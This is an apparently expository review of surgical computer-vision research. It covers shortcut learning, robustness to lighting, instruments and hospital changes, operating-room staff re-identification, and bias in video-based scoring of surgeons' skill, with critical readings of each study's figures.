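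An experiment with 1,000 artificial examples, each with 300 input variables, demonstrated the problem. One variable always indicated the right answer, and a larger one, the shortcut, indicated it in 90% of cases. A model trained with the standard loss classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the shortcut's link to the answer was reversed. The model had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised noise for the rest.

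With this kind of loss, the surgical network reached a mean consistency of 0.897, better than with ordinary training and close to the result with pasted instruments. Pasting two instruments did better in a statistical comparison of individual frame pairs (p = 0.0148), with the same caveat about training runs. The modified loss does not require cut-outs or knowing that instruments are the problem, so it may be more useful for clues that nobody has noticed. The theory assumes that the image determines the label, but inflamed tissue can hide the ducts. Protserov and colleagues add that the method may not suit networks trained with other losses, such as those based on the Dice score.

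### Simulated changes of light

The light sits on the laparoscopic camera, so surgeons generally aim it at the place where they are working. Protserov and colleagues had no clips in which only the light moved, so they simulated the change. They converted each test image to a colour format with a separate lightness value from 0 to 100, then added a round, soft-edged bright spot that raised lightness by 20 to 50 points at its peak. For each image they made 50 versions with the spot centred in the predicted safe zone, 50 in the predicted dangerous zone and 50 anywhere. They counted how many pixels changed class.

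Predictions changed most when the bright spot was in the predicted safe zone, where a surgeon would usually point the light. On average, 5% of the pixels that the network had first labelled dangerous became safe, and another 5% became background. With a network trained on images with bright spots at random positions, these shares fell to 1.5% and 3.3%. The averages do not show where the pixels that became safe lie, and a thin strip along the edge of the dangerous zone matters less than a patch over the bile duct.

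This evidence for a shortcut is weaker than the evidence about instruments. If the network had learned that bright tissue is safe, dangerous pixels should mostly have changed to safe, but just as many changed to background. An ordinary distribution shift could also explain the changes, since the training images had no such bright spots. Information loss could explain them too, because adding 50 to lightness values of 60 and 70 raises both to the maximum of 100 and erases the difference between them.

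The improvement may also be overstated, because the network was tested on the same kind of artificial spot it had trained on. Turning a real light away from one area also darkens that area, which the simulation leaves out.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

A network that produced the same map for every image would have a perfect consistency score of 1. Protserov and colleagues therefore also checked accuracy on the annotated test images. The network trained with two pasted instruments and bright spots was about as accurate as the ordinary network, or slightly more accurate.

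If the network is right about a frame with the instrument in its usual place and gives the same answer when the instrument moves, it is also right about the second frame. Consistency scores are therefore more informative alongside accuracy figures, but here the two come from different images, which limits this inference. The surgeons in the clips are also much like those in the training data, so the clips may contain few of the instrument positions in which a trainee would endanger the bile duct.

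A large gain in accuracy is unlikely on this test set, because the shortcut works there. Protserov and colleagues point out that the benefit should appear in operations by less experienced surgeons, but they have not tested the network on any, and they describe their concern for trainees as a reasoned expectation. Collecting videos of such operations is probably the most important next step. An easier step would be to have experts outline the zones in a single frame of each of the 23 clips. The tissue hardly moves within a clip, so one outline could serve for all of its frames, much as one mask served for every repetition of the robot's motion.

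Seidlitz, Sellner and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Geometric Domain Shifts in Semantic Segmentation*, did have correct labels for their unusual scenes. They trained networks to outline organs in photographs of open surgery on pigs, and tested them on pigs that had supplied no training images. Their images included 94 real ones in which cloths covered every organ but one, and 142 in which gloved hands hid part of the scene. They report that in unfamiliar surroundings the Dice score dropped by 46% on colour photographs and by 45% on images from a camera that recorded 100 wavelengths of light. Networks that processed whole images lost more than those that processed small pieces, which suggests that the whole-image networks had relied on an organ's neighbours to recognise it.

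To fix this, they copied organs and their labels from one training image into another. This improved scores by up to 67% on colour photographs and raised performance on the real unusual images to the level on ordinary ones. It worked better than the other augmentations they tried, including blacking out rectangles, which fits the poor result of the black instrument shapes. The experiment supports pasting because it measured accuracy under changed conditions, but it covered organs in open surgery on pigs.

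### Recognising staff by their shoes

Cameras in the operating room can also record the staff. A system that recognises the same person across operations could help researchers study how teams work together, but clothing can mislead it. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (Wang, Czempiel and colleagues, 2025) compares two datasets of simulated knee operations. In 4D-OR, five people acted out ten operations with their own clothes and shoes visible under the gowns. In MM-OR, 13 clinicians performed 11 robotic operations in standard surgical clothing.

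They trained networks on colour images of each person and used heat maps to see which areas influenced the predictions. In 4D-OR, these were mainly the head and feet, where people differed in eyewear and shoes. In MM-OR, the heat maps showed no clear focus. Swapping the shoes in the images would be a stronger test of whether the networks rely on them.

The alternative was to use the body's shape. Depth cameras measure how far away each point in the room is, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. *Beyond Role-Based Surgical Domain Modeling* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure. Software separates each person's points from the rest of the room and draws them from eight directions as pictures that contain distance but no colour. A network turns a short sequence of these pictures into features, and training brings the features of the same person's sequences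 close together. For a new group of staff, the system needs ten labelled sequences per person, and it matches later sequences to these.

The table gives the percentage of sequences that each version identified correctly, averaged over people. The street data show 1,050 people walking outdoors.

| Training data | Test data | Colour images | 3D shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4D-OR | 4D-OR | 96.9 | 96.0 |
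| MM-OR | MM-OR | 73.2 | 85.7 |
| 4D-OR | MM-OR | 47.0 | 65.9 |
| MM-OR | 4D-OR | 54.7 | 89.4 |
| Street | 4D-OR | 65.1 | 90.1 |
| Street | MM-OR | 62.8 | 76.6 |

The colour network trained on 4D-OR did very well on 4D-OR but scored 47.0% on MM-OR, where the distinctive shoes were gone. This fits a shortcut, but MM-OR is also harder because it has 13 people instead of five. In the fourth row, the colour network trained on MM-OR scored only 54.7% on 4D-OR, even though it could have used the shoes there. It had probably never learned to use shoes, because the MM-OR staff dressed alike, so its loss looks more like the result of an ordinary shift between datasets than of a shortcut.

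Replacing colour with depth was not enough on its own. An existing depth method that enlarged each person to fill the picture scored 63.0% when trained on the street data and tested on MM-OR, below the 68.2% of a stronger colour method. Wang and colleagues instead drew everyone at the same scale, from the floor to a height of two metres, so that taller people appeared taller. Removing this fixed scale lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 70.4% when the method was trained on the street data and tested on 4D-OR.

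Shape can also contain false clues. When Wang and colleagues plotted the features of their depth network, people clustered by height, but also by equipment such as surgeons' helmets. Surgeons wear helmets because of their role, so a network that relied on them could confuse two surgeons, or fail to recognise one who worked the next operation without a helmet.

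## Moving a surgical video model to another camera or hospital

A hospital that adopts a surgical video model usually differs in several ways from the hospital that supplied the training videos. It may have a different camera, instruments from other manufacturers, or surgeons who do the steps in a different order, and any of these can lower the model's score.

### One change at a time

In 2022, researchers in Japan tested some of these differences separately, using 5,238 images from 128 operations. They trained a network to outline three instruments: ultrasonic shears, an electrocautery device and one model of grasping forceps. The 4,074 training images came from 85 bowel operations, all filmed with the same camera system. They then tested the network on four sets of images from other patients. One set matched the training conditions, and each of the others differed in one respect.

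| What changed | Test images | Videos | Average precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 369 | 10 | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Camera system | 103 | 5 | 0.866 | 0.671 |
| Model of forceps | 124 | 3 | 0.772 | 0.676 |
| Type of operation | 223 | 16 | 0.588 | 0.395 |

Average precision combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Here an instrument counted as found only if the network's outline and the expert's had an intersection over union above 0.75. The scores are averages over five training runs.

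Changing the type of operation hurt performance the most, although the camera and instruments stayed the same. Average precision was 0.782 for stomach operations, 0.513 for liver and 0.468 for gallbladder. The main visible difference is the tissue behind the instruments. In the robot competition, new tissue reduced the networks' performance much less, but they had been trained with general augmentation, and UNet++'s performance fell almost four times as much without it. The Japanese researchers only flipped their training images, so better augmentation might have prevented part of the drop between types of operation.

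The score on the forceps test depends partly on how the instruments are labeled. The network had trained on one model of forceps, and the researchers counted its answer as correct if it gave the same label to two other types of forceps and a needle holder. A hospital that didn't put needle holders in the same category would get a different score from the same network.

It is unclear whether the new camera or the new forceps reduced performance more. Average precision was lower with the new forceps, but intersection over union was almost the same for both changes. The two measures are also hard to reconcile for one of the two new cameras, where the network had an average precision of 0.893 and a mean intersection over union of 0.608. To reach that average precision, the network must have found at least 89% of the instruments with an overlap above 0.75, which would put the mean at 0.67 or more.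 The reported mean may be lower because the researchers included false detections.

### One operation in London, Milan and Beijing

In practice, these differences usually occur together. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming artificial intelligence for cross-centre analysis of robotic prostatectomy workflows*, studied 114 recordings of robotic prostate removal. Surgeons free the bladder from the abdominal wall, cut through the bladder neck, where the bladder meets the prostate, free the prostate and stitch the bladder to the urethra. The model has to name the current step once a second.

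For ethical reasons, the researchers could not pool the recordings, so they trained a separate model in each city, on 30 recordings in London, 30 in Milan and 28 in Beijing. They tested each model on other recordings from its own hospital, and also ran the Milan and Beijing models on the nine London test recordings. The table gives the percentage of frames that each model labelled correctly and its average error in step duration. The confidence intervals come from resampling whole recordings.

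| Training hospital | Test recordings | Frames correct | 95% interval | Duration error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 9 from London | 93.0 | 89.1–95.7 | 1.30 |
| Milan | 10 from Milan | 87.1 | 83.5–90.0 | 1.85 |
| Beijing | 7 from Beijing | 89.4 | 78.3–95.6 | 1.14 |
| Milan | 9 from London | 72.3 | 64.3–78.5 | 4.58 |
| Beijing | 9 from London | 62.7 | 55.6–69.1 | 6.83 |

The Milan model was 14.9 points less accurate in London than at its own hospital, and the Beijing model was 26.7 points less accurate. These drops probably understate the effect of having no local training data, because the London recordings seem to be easier to label. The London model labelled 93.0% of the same London frames correctly, 20.7 points more than the Milan model and 30.3 more than the Beijing model.

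The Milan model scored 9.6 points higher in London than the Beijing model, but the interval for that difference runs from 19.5 points in Milan's favour to 1.2 in Beijing's. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because Liu and colleagues trained each model once. An earlier London model that they trained separately scored 87.1% on the same nine recordings, 5.9 points below the one in the table.

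### Where the models failed

The overall scores hide large differences between steps. The table gives recall on the London recordings, in per cent, for the six main steps.

| Step | London model | Milan model | Beijing model | Average of Milan and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing the bladder | 95.8 | 55.0 | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| Cutting the front of the bladder neck | 84.0 | 36.8 | 23.7 | 31.2 |
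| Dissecting the back of the bladder neck and the seminal vesicles | 91.8 | 49.4 | 13.3 | 26.4 |
| Freeing the back of the prostate and the nerves beside it | 91.5 | 74.2 | 52.8 | 77.4 |
| Dissecting the tip of the prostate | 79.5 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Joining the bladder to the urethra | 99.1 | 96.2 | 82.0 | 97.2 |

The Beijing model recognised almost every frame in which surgeons were freeing the bladder, but it also applied this label to 73% of the frames in which they were cutting the front of the bladder neck. It mistook 48% of the frames from the back of the bladder neck for the next step. The Milan model missed almost half of the frames in which surgeons were freeing the bladder, but it was right 93% of the time when it used that label.

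The models could estimate a step's duration poorly even when recall was high. On average, the Beijing model assigned 26.0 minutes per recording to freeing the bladder, compared with the experts' 16.8. About 16.3 of the model's minutes were correct, and the other 9.6 belonged to other steps. It assigned 2.1 minutes to the back of the bladder neck, where the true average was 15.9. The Milan model recognised 91% of the footage filmed outside the body, but it estimated 14.8 minutes of such footage per recording when there were 4.8. Researchers have used step durations to compare surgeons' skill, and errors of this size could make a surgeon look much faster or slower than they were.

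The models also changed labels much more often than the experts, who marked 195 changes of step in the nine London recordings. The Milan model changed its label 4,856 times, or about once every 12 seconds, and even the London model did so 832 times. Liu and colleagues did not smooth the predictions. A filter that ignored very short segments would probably remove many of these changes, but it would not help where the model mislabelled most of a step.

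### Averaging the Milan and Beijing models

Since the two models were good at different steps, Liu and colleagues averaged their probabilities for each frame and chose the most likely step. This gave 75.4% accuracy on the London recordings, compared with 72.3% for the Milan model alone. The 95% interval for the 3.2-point gain runs from −1.3 to 9.2, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a sizeable gain. The average duration error fell only slightly, from 4.58 to 4.44 minutes.

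Averaging the two models' probabilities kept the Beijing model's strength at recognising when surgeons were freeing the bladder, but lost much of the Milan model's strength at the back of the bladder neck. Recall for that step fell from 49.4% to 26.4%, and the duration error rose from 7.3 to 11.6 minutes. Averaging favours the more confident model, even when it is wrong. For example, if a frame shows the back of the bladder neck, the Milan model might give that step 60% and the next step 30%, while the Beijing model gives them 10% and 80%. The averages are 35% and 55%, so the combined answer is wrong. Using the more confident model's answer in each frame gave similar accuracy (74.9%).

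Choosing the better model for each step would avoid this, but the hospital would need its own labelled recordings to know which one is better. It could also use those recordings to retrain one of the models. Liu and colleagues decided to try averaging after seeing the London results, and they describe the experiment as exploratory.

### Different steps in a different order

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from differences in the operations themselves. All 39 London recordings followed the same order of steps. In all 40 Milan recordings, surgeons started work on the back of the bladder neck and the seminal vesicles before freeing the bladder, and in 39 they returned to that work later. In 27 of the 35 Beijing recordings, surgeons dissected the tip of the prostate before cutting the front of the bladder neck, which never happened in the London recordings.

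The label sets differed too. Milan's included lymph node removal, which surgeons did not perform in the London recordings. Beijing's included this step and a local label for one surgical approach. The models could still output these labels in London, where every such output counted as an error.

The order probably matters to this model because of how it remembers earlier parts of the operation. The model combines the latest 20 seconds of video with 64 stored numbers, which it updates once a second by the rule

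m_j(t) = max(m_j(t − 1), k_j(t))

where k_j(t) is the response of memory channel j to the current moment. Each channel therefore keeps the strongest response since the recording began. In most Beijing operations, the memory has already registered the dissection of the tip of the prostate when the surgeon reaches the front of the bladder neck. In London it has not, which could be why the Beijing model so often labelled this step as freeing the bladder. The Milan model may have missed much of the bladder step for a similar reason, because in Milan the seminal vesicles always came first.

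A further experiment weakly supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models with eight memory channels and noted when each channel reached its final value. On a scale where 1 means the channels did so in the same order in every recording, agreement was 0.665 in London, where the steps always came in the same order. It was 0.181 in Milan and 0.252 in Beijing, not far above the 0.10 to 0.14 expected by chance. The memory thus seems to reflect the order of the steps, but the experiment does not show that a wrong order caused the errors. The hospitals also differed in equipment, training recordings and the network that turned each image into features, and Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate these causes.

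A few additional tests could separate them:

- **Label sets.** Remove the two labels that London does not use from the models' outputs and score the same recordings again. This requires no new training.
- **Order of steps.** Cut the Beijing test recordings at the boundaries between steps and play the pieces to the Beijing model in London's order. The camera, the surgeons and the labels stay the same, so a fall in accuracy would come from the order. The rearranged video would sometimes show tissue already cut before the step that cuts it, so this test could overstate the effect.
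- **Memory.** Train a version of each model without the memory. If the loss in London shrinks, the memory's reliance on the order of steps was part of the problem.
- **Labelling habits.** Ask the annotators at each hospital to label some of the same recordings. Liu and colleagues used common definitions of the steps, but did not measure how well annotators agreed.
- **Equipment.** Record surgeons who operate in the same way at two hospitals with different cameras.

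For example, suppose the Beijing model scored 75% on its own recordings in London's order. About 14 of the 26.7 points it lost in London could then come from the order, and better colour correction could recover at most the other 12 or so.

### Training on videos from more hospitals

Bar, Neimark and colleagues (2020), some of them at the surgical-video company Theator, had measured the effect of a new hospital on a much larger scale. For *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications*, they collected 1,243 videos of gallbladder removal from six medical centres and more than 50 surgeons. One network estimated the current step from clips of about two and a half seconds. A second network read those estimates forwards and backwards across the whole video, so the system could only work after the operation had ended. With 745 training videos, it correctly labelled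 91.7% of the seconds in the test videos.

Bar and colleagues left out one centre, which had supplied 1,002 of the videos, and trained on 95 videos from the other centres. The system then scored 89.6% on test videos from those centres and 79.2% on videos from the omitted centre. Further training on 50 videos from the omitted centre raised its score there to 88%, and 200 videos raised it to 90%.

Training on videos from several centres therefore did not prevent a loss of about ten points at a new one, though 95 videos is a small training set. In a separate experiment, training on 50 videos drawn from the whole collection gave an accuracy of about 80% on the mixed test set. About four fifths of the collection came from the large centre, so 95 videos from elsewhere seem to have trained the model about as well as 50 mostly local ones. The loss was smaller than in the prostate study. This may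 be because gallbladder removal has a fairly fixed sequence of steps, one team labelled all the videos by the same rules, and Bar and colleagues excluded operations with an unusual approach and operations converted to open surgery.

The HeiChole benchmark shows no obvious drop in performance at an unseen hospital. For a 2019 competition, Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis*, collected 33 videos of gallbladder removal from three German hospitals. The training set had 12 videos each from Heidelberg University Hospital and Salem Hospital. The test set had three from each of these and three from a hospital in Sinsheim that was not in the training set. The best methods scored highest on the Salem videos and lowest on the Heidelberg videos, with Sinsheim generally in between.

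The difficulty of the operations explains at least part of this. Wagner and colleagues rated each operation from 1 (easy) to 5. All three operations at Sinsheim, the new hospital, were rated 1, as were eight of the 15 at Salem, whereas four of the 15 at Heidelberg were rated 4 or 5. Sinsheim also used the same type of camera as Salem, one of the training hospitals, and one kind of grasping instrument appeared at both but not at Heidelberg. A fairer test is to compare a hospital's scores from models trained with and without its videos, as Bar and colleagues did.

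The best entry submitted in time had an average F1 score of 65.4%, and a late entry reached 68.8%. Wagner and colleagues contrast these scores with the 91% reported earlier for Cholec80, a set of 80 gallbladder videos from one centre, but the 91% is an average precision, not an F1 score, so the size of the gap means little. They suggest that the task was harder on their videos because the steps followed a less rigid order, which fits the prostate results.

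Other studies have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite one on stomach bypass surgery, in which models transferred poorly between centres but did better after training on data from several. They also cite one on gallbladder surgery, in which models trained on data from many centres lost relatively little performance at new ones.

### Adapting with a few labelled images

Labelling 50 whole operations takes skilled staff a long time. In *Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a model with far less labelling, using a written description of each step, a few labelled images per step and a diagram of which steps can follow which. The diagram makes their method unusual because it gives the model information about how the hospital works, which correcting colours or rescaling features cannot supply.

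They started from PeskaVLP, a model that had learned to match images with text from recorded surgical lectures, and kept its weights fixed. The adaptation has three parts:

1. A small classifier learns the hospital's steps. For an image with features f, the score of step k is f · (w_k + α_k · t_k). Here t_k contains the features of the hospital's written description, and training on the labelled images sets w_k and α_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
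2. A program generates artificial sequences of steps by moving through the diagram at random, within a minimum and maximum duration for each step. A second network learns from these sequences to clean up noisy ones, and later applies this to the model's predictions.
3. For each new video, the system makes predictions by three routes, using the classifier, the written descriptions and the labelled images. It then adjusts two small layers until the routes agree better, a form of test-time adaptation.

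The table gives the F1 score in per cent for three types of operation. The last column has published scores for conventional networks trained on all the labelled data.

| Videos | 1 image per step | 16 images per step | 32 images per step | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder (Cholec80) | 44.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 80.3 |
| Stomach bypass, Bern | 24.3 | 38.7 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Hysterectomy | 51.5 | 58.9 | 60.4 | – |

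The result Yuan and colleagues emphasise, that 32 images per step outperformed full training, held only for Bern, where full training had worked badly. The margin was 1.1 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 2.0 across the three random choices of images. For gallbladder surgery, the adapted model was still almost 25 points behind full training, and going from 16 images to 32 added less than a point. For stomach bypass videos from Strasbourg, 16 images per step gave about 52%, compared with 71.1% for full training.

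The researchers also tested whether one hospital could use another's diagram of the order of surgical steps. Strasbourg and Bern define the steps of a stomach bypass differently and follow different procedures. With 16 images per step, the Strasbourg score was about 42% without a diagram, 52% with Strasbourg's own diagram and 39% with Bern's, so a diagram with the wrong order was worse than none. In Bern, however, the score was higher with the Strasbourg diagram (41.6%) than with Bern's own (38.7%), and the Strasbourg diagram was also ahead with 32 images. Bern's diagram may have allowed so many orders that it corrected few mistakes, though the researchers did not test this.

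### Training a network to ignore style

Some methods try to prepare a network for any new hospital in advance, without examples from it. Ali, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *RobustSurg*, trained a network to outline organs and instruments in gallbladder surgery while ignoring the image's style, meaning its colours, lighting and texture. They used instance normalization. Because it can also discard useful information, they added a step to put some of it back:

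F_out = F_norm + a · (F − F_norm)

The difference between the original feature map F and the normalized map F_norm is what normalization removed. The network learns a weight a between 0 and 1 for each feature map, and it is trained to favor restoring the removed parts that make its predictions more certain.

A further step compares each training image with a copy that has altered colours and measures how strongly the features vary together in each. Correlations that differ a lot between the two probably reflect style, so training suppresses them.

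Ali and colleagues trained on 80% of 8,080 images from Strasbourg and tested on images from two of the German hospitals in HeiChole. They also applied the method to gut examinations, training on images taken in ordinary white light and testing on images taken in narrow-band light, which makes blood vessels stand out. The table gives the mean intersection over union in per cent. The plain network is DeepLabv3+, a widely used design for outlining objects.

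| Task and change | Plain network, familiar images | Plain network, new images | New method, familiar images | New method, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery, German hospital 1 | 87.7 | 44.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| Gallbladder surgery, German hospital 2 | 87.7 | 41.0 | 89.3 | 50.4 |
| Polyps, narrow-band light | 81.4 | 64.3 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
| Barrett's oesophagus, narrow-band light | 88.2 | 60.7 | 91.5 | 86.9 |

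When only the light changed, the method recovered most of the lost performance, about 82% for polyps and 95% for Barrett's oesophagus (an abnormal lining of the gullet). At the two new hospitals, it gained only 4.1 and 9.4 points. The paper's main reported improvement, 23%, is the relative gain at the second hospital.

The scores for familiar and new hospitals also cover different sets of structures. The familiar score averages 13 classes, including some difficult ones such as the cystic duct, while the German images have only eight. On those eight classes, the plain network scored 93.6% on the Strasbourg images, so its real loss was about 49 points at one hospital and 53 at the other. The new method recovered 8% and 18% of those losses, respectively.

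Instruments were a particular problem. For the electrocautery hook, the plain network's score fell from 91.8% to 20.4% and 17.9%, while the new method scored 27.4% and 23.6%. The German hospitals used instruments from other manufacturers, and ignoring colour and texture does not help a network recognise an unfamiliar shape. Some of the loss may come from the labels, because Ali and colleagues drew the German outlines by their own rules and the network could still assign pixels to classes, such as connective tissue, that the German labels do not contain.

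The German test set also has only 150 images from a single operation at each of the two hospitals, so the results depend heavily on those two patients. The high score on familiar images is probably too optimistic as well, because Ali and colleagues split the Strasbourg images at random, which can put similar neighbouring video frames in both the training and test sets. The gain in narrow-band light is more convincing evidence that the method removes style, because the new images differ from the training images mainly in the light.

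### Large surgical models at several hospitals

Large vision-language models could in principle learn enough surgery from public data to work with any camera at any hospital. In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 2.8 million images from 23 public datasets. They then used about 320,000 examples of written reasoning to teach it to describe first the instruments and tissue, then what the instruments are doing, and finally the step of the operation. GPT-5.1 wrote the initial examples, and later training rewarded correct final answers.

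Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 6,145 images from five hospitals in China and France, drawn from six datasets held out of training. It averaged 60.0% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 44.9% for an earlier surgical version of their base model. In recognising steps of gallbladder surgery, it beat the best alternative by 36.9 points at Renji Hospital in Shanghai and by 17.2 in Strasbourg. They attribute this to the reasoning steps, but the earlier version seems to have had much less surgical training data, which could also explain the gap.

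The Strasbourg result is weak evidence of transfer to a new hospital, because Cholec80, one of the main training sets, also came from Strasbourg. The model's accuracy was 80.9% on Cholec80's test images and 79.8% on the separate Strasbourg images.

On two other datasets, the model judged whether surgeons had achieved the "critical view of safety", a set of three conditions that should be met before they cut the cystic duct, such as having cleared the fat from the area around it. The model was right for 92.5% of answers at West China Hospital and 87.4% at Nanfang Hospital. On the first condition at West China, its accuracy was 84.8%, and four other models all scored exactly 84.3%. Those four probably gave the same answer for every image, so on this condition the new model was barely better than a constant answer. Its advantage came mainly from the second condition, where it reached 97.1% and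 the best other model 85.0%.

The Nanfang test appears to have only 87 questions, since all its published overall scores are multiples of 1/87. This fits 29 images with three questions each. If so, the model answered 76 correctly, and a few more mistakes would have changed its score noticeably.

On public datasets, Jiang and colleagues' model averaged 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for GPT-5.1 and 29.8% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from sending the five hospitals' images to commercial services, so the comparison between hospitals covers only models they could run on their own computers.

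## Bias in video-based scoring of surgical skill

Models that score surgical skill judge the surgeon, unlike models that identify the steps of an operation. Hospitals may one day use these scores to decide who can operate without supervision, so it matters whether the errors affect some surgeons more than others. Earlier work on bias in medical AI had looked at patients. In *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tested for bias among surgeons at three hospitals.

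### SAIS and its labels

The SAIS system rates clips of 5 to 30 seconds as low or high skill. The clips show surgeons joining the bladder to the urethra after robotic prostate removal, a step that takes about 24 stitches. Separately trained networks rate needle handling (grasping the needle with a robotic arm) and needle driving (pushing it through the tissue). Each network computes features from the frames and from the motion between neighbouring frames, weights the frames by attention, and outputs a probability of high skill, with clips above 0.5 rated as high.

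The labels came from human raters using a scoring scheme called EASE. The companion paper, *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023), gives the rules. Needle handling is low skill if the surgeon grasps the needle three or more times. Needle driving is low skill if the surgeon adjusts the needle four or more times or pulls it back out. Raters practised until they agreed on more than 80% of clips, and when they disagreed later, the clip received the lowest score.

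Kiyasseh and colleagues trained SAIS on 78 videos from 19 surgeons, all at the University of Southern California (USC). They tested it on held-out USC videos, on 60 videos from 18 surgeons at St. Antonius Hospital in Gronau, Germany, and on 20 videos from five surgeons at Houston Methodist Hospital. They repeated the training on ten random splits and averaged the results.

### Marking skill down and marking it up

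*Underskilling* means rating a high-skill clip as low, and *overskilling* means rating a low-skill clip as high. Kiyasseh and colleagues measure both from the viewpoint of someone who receives the verdict:

negative predictive value (NPV) = share of the clips rated low by SAIS that the raters also rated low

positive predictive value (PPV) = share of the clips rated high by SAIS that the raters also rated high

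If SAIS rates 100 clips as low and the raters agree about 75, the NPV is 0.75 and SAIS has wrongly marked down 25 clips. An underskilling bias is a difference in NPV between groups, and an overskilling bias is a difference in PPV. The groupings were:

- the surgeon's caseload, with novices at up to 100 robotic operations in their career and experts above that
- the volume of the patient's prostate, up to 49 ml (the USC median) or larger
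- the severity of the patient's cancer, measured by the Gleason score
- gender, for medical students who stitched a gel model with the same kind of robot

Surgeons have little control over a patient's prostate volume or cancer severity. Kiyasseh and colleagues include both because patients differ between hospitals. A system that marks surgeons down more often when the prostate is small would disadvantage those who treat many such patients.

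| Task and hospital | Groups compared | NPV, first group | NPV, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling, USC | Smaller / larger prostate | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Handling, St. Antonius | Smaller / larger prostate | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Handling, Houston | Smaller / larger prostate | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Handling, USC | Novice / expert | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Driving, USC | Novice / expert | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Driving, Houston | Novice / expert | 0.57 | 0.80 |

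SAIS was less reliable for smaller prostates at all three hospitals, but the gap between surgeons with high and low caseloads changed direction between hospitals. In needle driving, SAIS wrongly marked down experts more often at USC and novices more often in Houston. Kiyasseh and colleagues also found overskilling bias, where SAIS wrongly marked up some groups more often than others. Both the marking-down and marking-up biases persisted when they used three skill levels instead of two.

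The 23-point gap in Houston is the largest in the table and the least certain. Houston had only five surgeons, so at most four were novices, and one unusual surgeon could have produced the gap. The published error bars don't reflect this uncertainty, because they show variation between the ten trained models, which all scored the same Houston surgeons.

### Possible causes of the gaps

Some of the gaps could arise even if SAIS were equally accurate for every group of surgeons, because predictive values depend on how common low skill is. The raters marked 65% of novices' clips and 45% of experts' clips as low-skill. A model that correctly recognises 80% of low-skill clips and 80% of high-skill clips in both groups would rate 59 out of 100 novice clips as low-skill, 52 of them correctly, for an NPV of 0.88. Out of 100 expert clips, it would rate 47 as low-skill, 36 of them correctly, for an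 NPV of 0.77. The difference between these NPVs is about the size of the gap in needle driving at USC.

Differences in the share of low-skill clips can't explain the gap in needle handling at USC, where novices had the lower negative predictive value (NPV) although more of their clips were low-skill. They might explain part of the gap by prostate volume at St. Antonius, but to produce all of it, the share would have to be about 36% for smaller prostates and 65% for larger ones, a bigger difference than between novices and experts. Kiyasseh and colleagues balanced the test clips between low and high skill overall, but the shares could still differ between groups. They considered reporting the proportion of truly high-skill clips that SAIS rated as low, which would not depend on those shares, but preferred predictive values because users can judge from them how far to trust a rating. Reporting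 both would have settled whether differing shares caused the gaps.

The gaps could also arise if SAIS learned to recognise experience and used it as a shortcut, or if it had too few examples of some groups. Kiyasseh and colleagues tested both explanations by discarding training clips until each skill level had equal numbers from novices and experts. Caseload then carried no information about the label, but the caseload gap stayed about the same, which is good evidence against both explanations for that gap. However, they did not change the test clips, so a gap caused by novices and experts having different shares of low-skill clips would also have remained. They ran this test only for caseload, so both explanations remain possible for prostate volume and cancer severity.

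Their other check is weaker. They predicted the raters' verdict on needle handling from SAIS's probability and the surgeon's caseload together, and report an odds ratio of 2.27 for SAIS's probability. They conclude that caseload plays a minimal role, but a system that relied partly on caseload would pass this test too. The odds ratio also seems too small for a system as accurate as SAIS, unless they rescaled the probability. It equals the odds ratio that the two shares give for caseload alone, (65/35) / (45/55) = 2.27. This may be a coincidence, or the published odds ratio may be the one for caseload.

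SAIS could also recognise individual surgeons, as networks easily can from robot motion data. The splits kept each video in only one set, but a surgeon's videos could be in several. With 19 surgeons and 78 videos, most test surgeons at USC had probably supplied training clips too. SAIS does not seem to depend heavily on recognising surgeons, because its AUROC for needle handling was 0.873 at St. Antonius, where it had not trained on any of the surgeons, and 0.849 at USC. Splitting by surgeon would show whether this recognition affects the gaps.

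None of the experiments can detect bias in the human ratings, because the same raters labelled the training and test data. If they judged one group too harshly and SAIS learned to do the same, the bias would not show up in the NPV. The raters did not know the surgeons' caseload, and counting grasps leaves less room for opinion than forming a general impression. But the raters could still see how fluently a surgeon moved. The lowest-score rule could also hurt surgeons whose clips are hard to judge. If two raters each mistake 10% of high-skill clips for low, independently of each other, 19% of those clips would be labelled low. The da Vinci robot logs the angle of its grippers, so counting grasps from those logs might be an independent check.

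### Teaching SAIS which frames matter

Kiyasseh and colleagues suspected that SAIS was paying attention to irrelevant moments in the clips. Their remedy, TWIX ("training with explanations"), works as follows:

1. Two raters watch the low-skill USC clips and mark the stretches of time that justify the low rating. If one marks seconds 0 to 5 and the other 1 to 6, only seconds 1 to 5 count. About 30% of a typical clip ends up marked.
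2. A small classifier, added to SAIS, takes the features of each frame t and outputs an importance ŷ_t between 0 and 1.
3. The whole network trains on both tasks together, by minimising

   L = L_skill − Σ_t [ y_t · log ŷ_t + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − ŷ_t) ]

   where L_skill is the original loss and y_t is 1 for a marked frame and 0 for any other. For high-skill clips, which have no marks, only L_skill applies.
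4. For a new clip, SAIS needs no human marks. It outputs a skill rating and an importance for each frame, which could show a trainee where the problem was.

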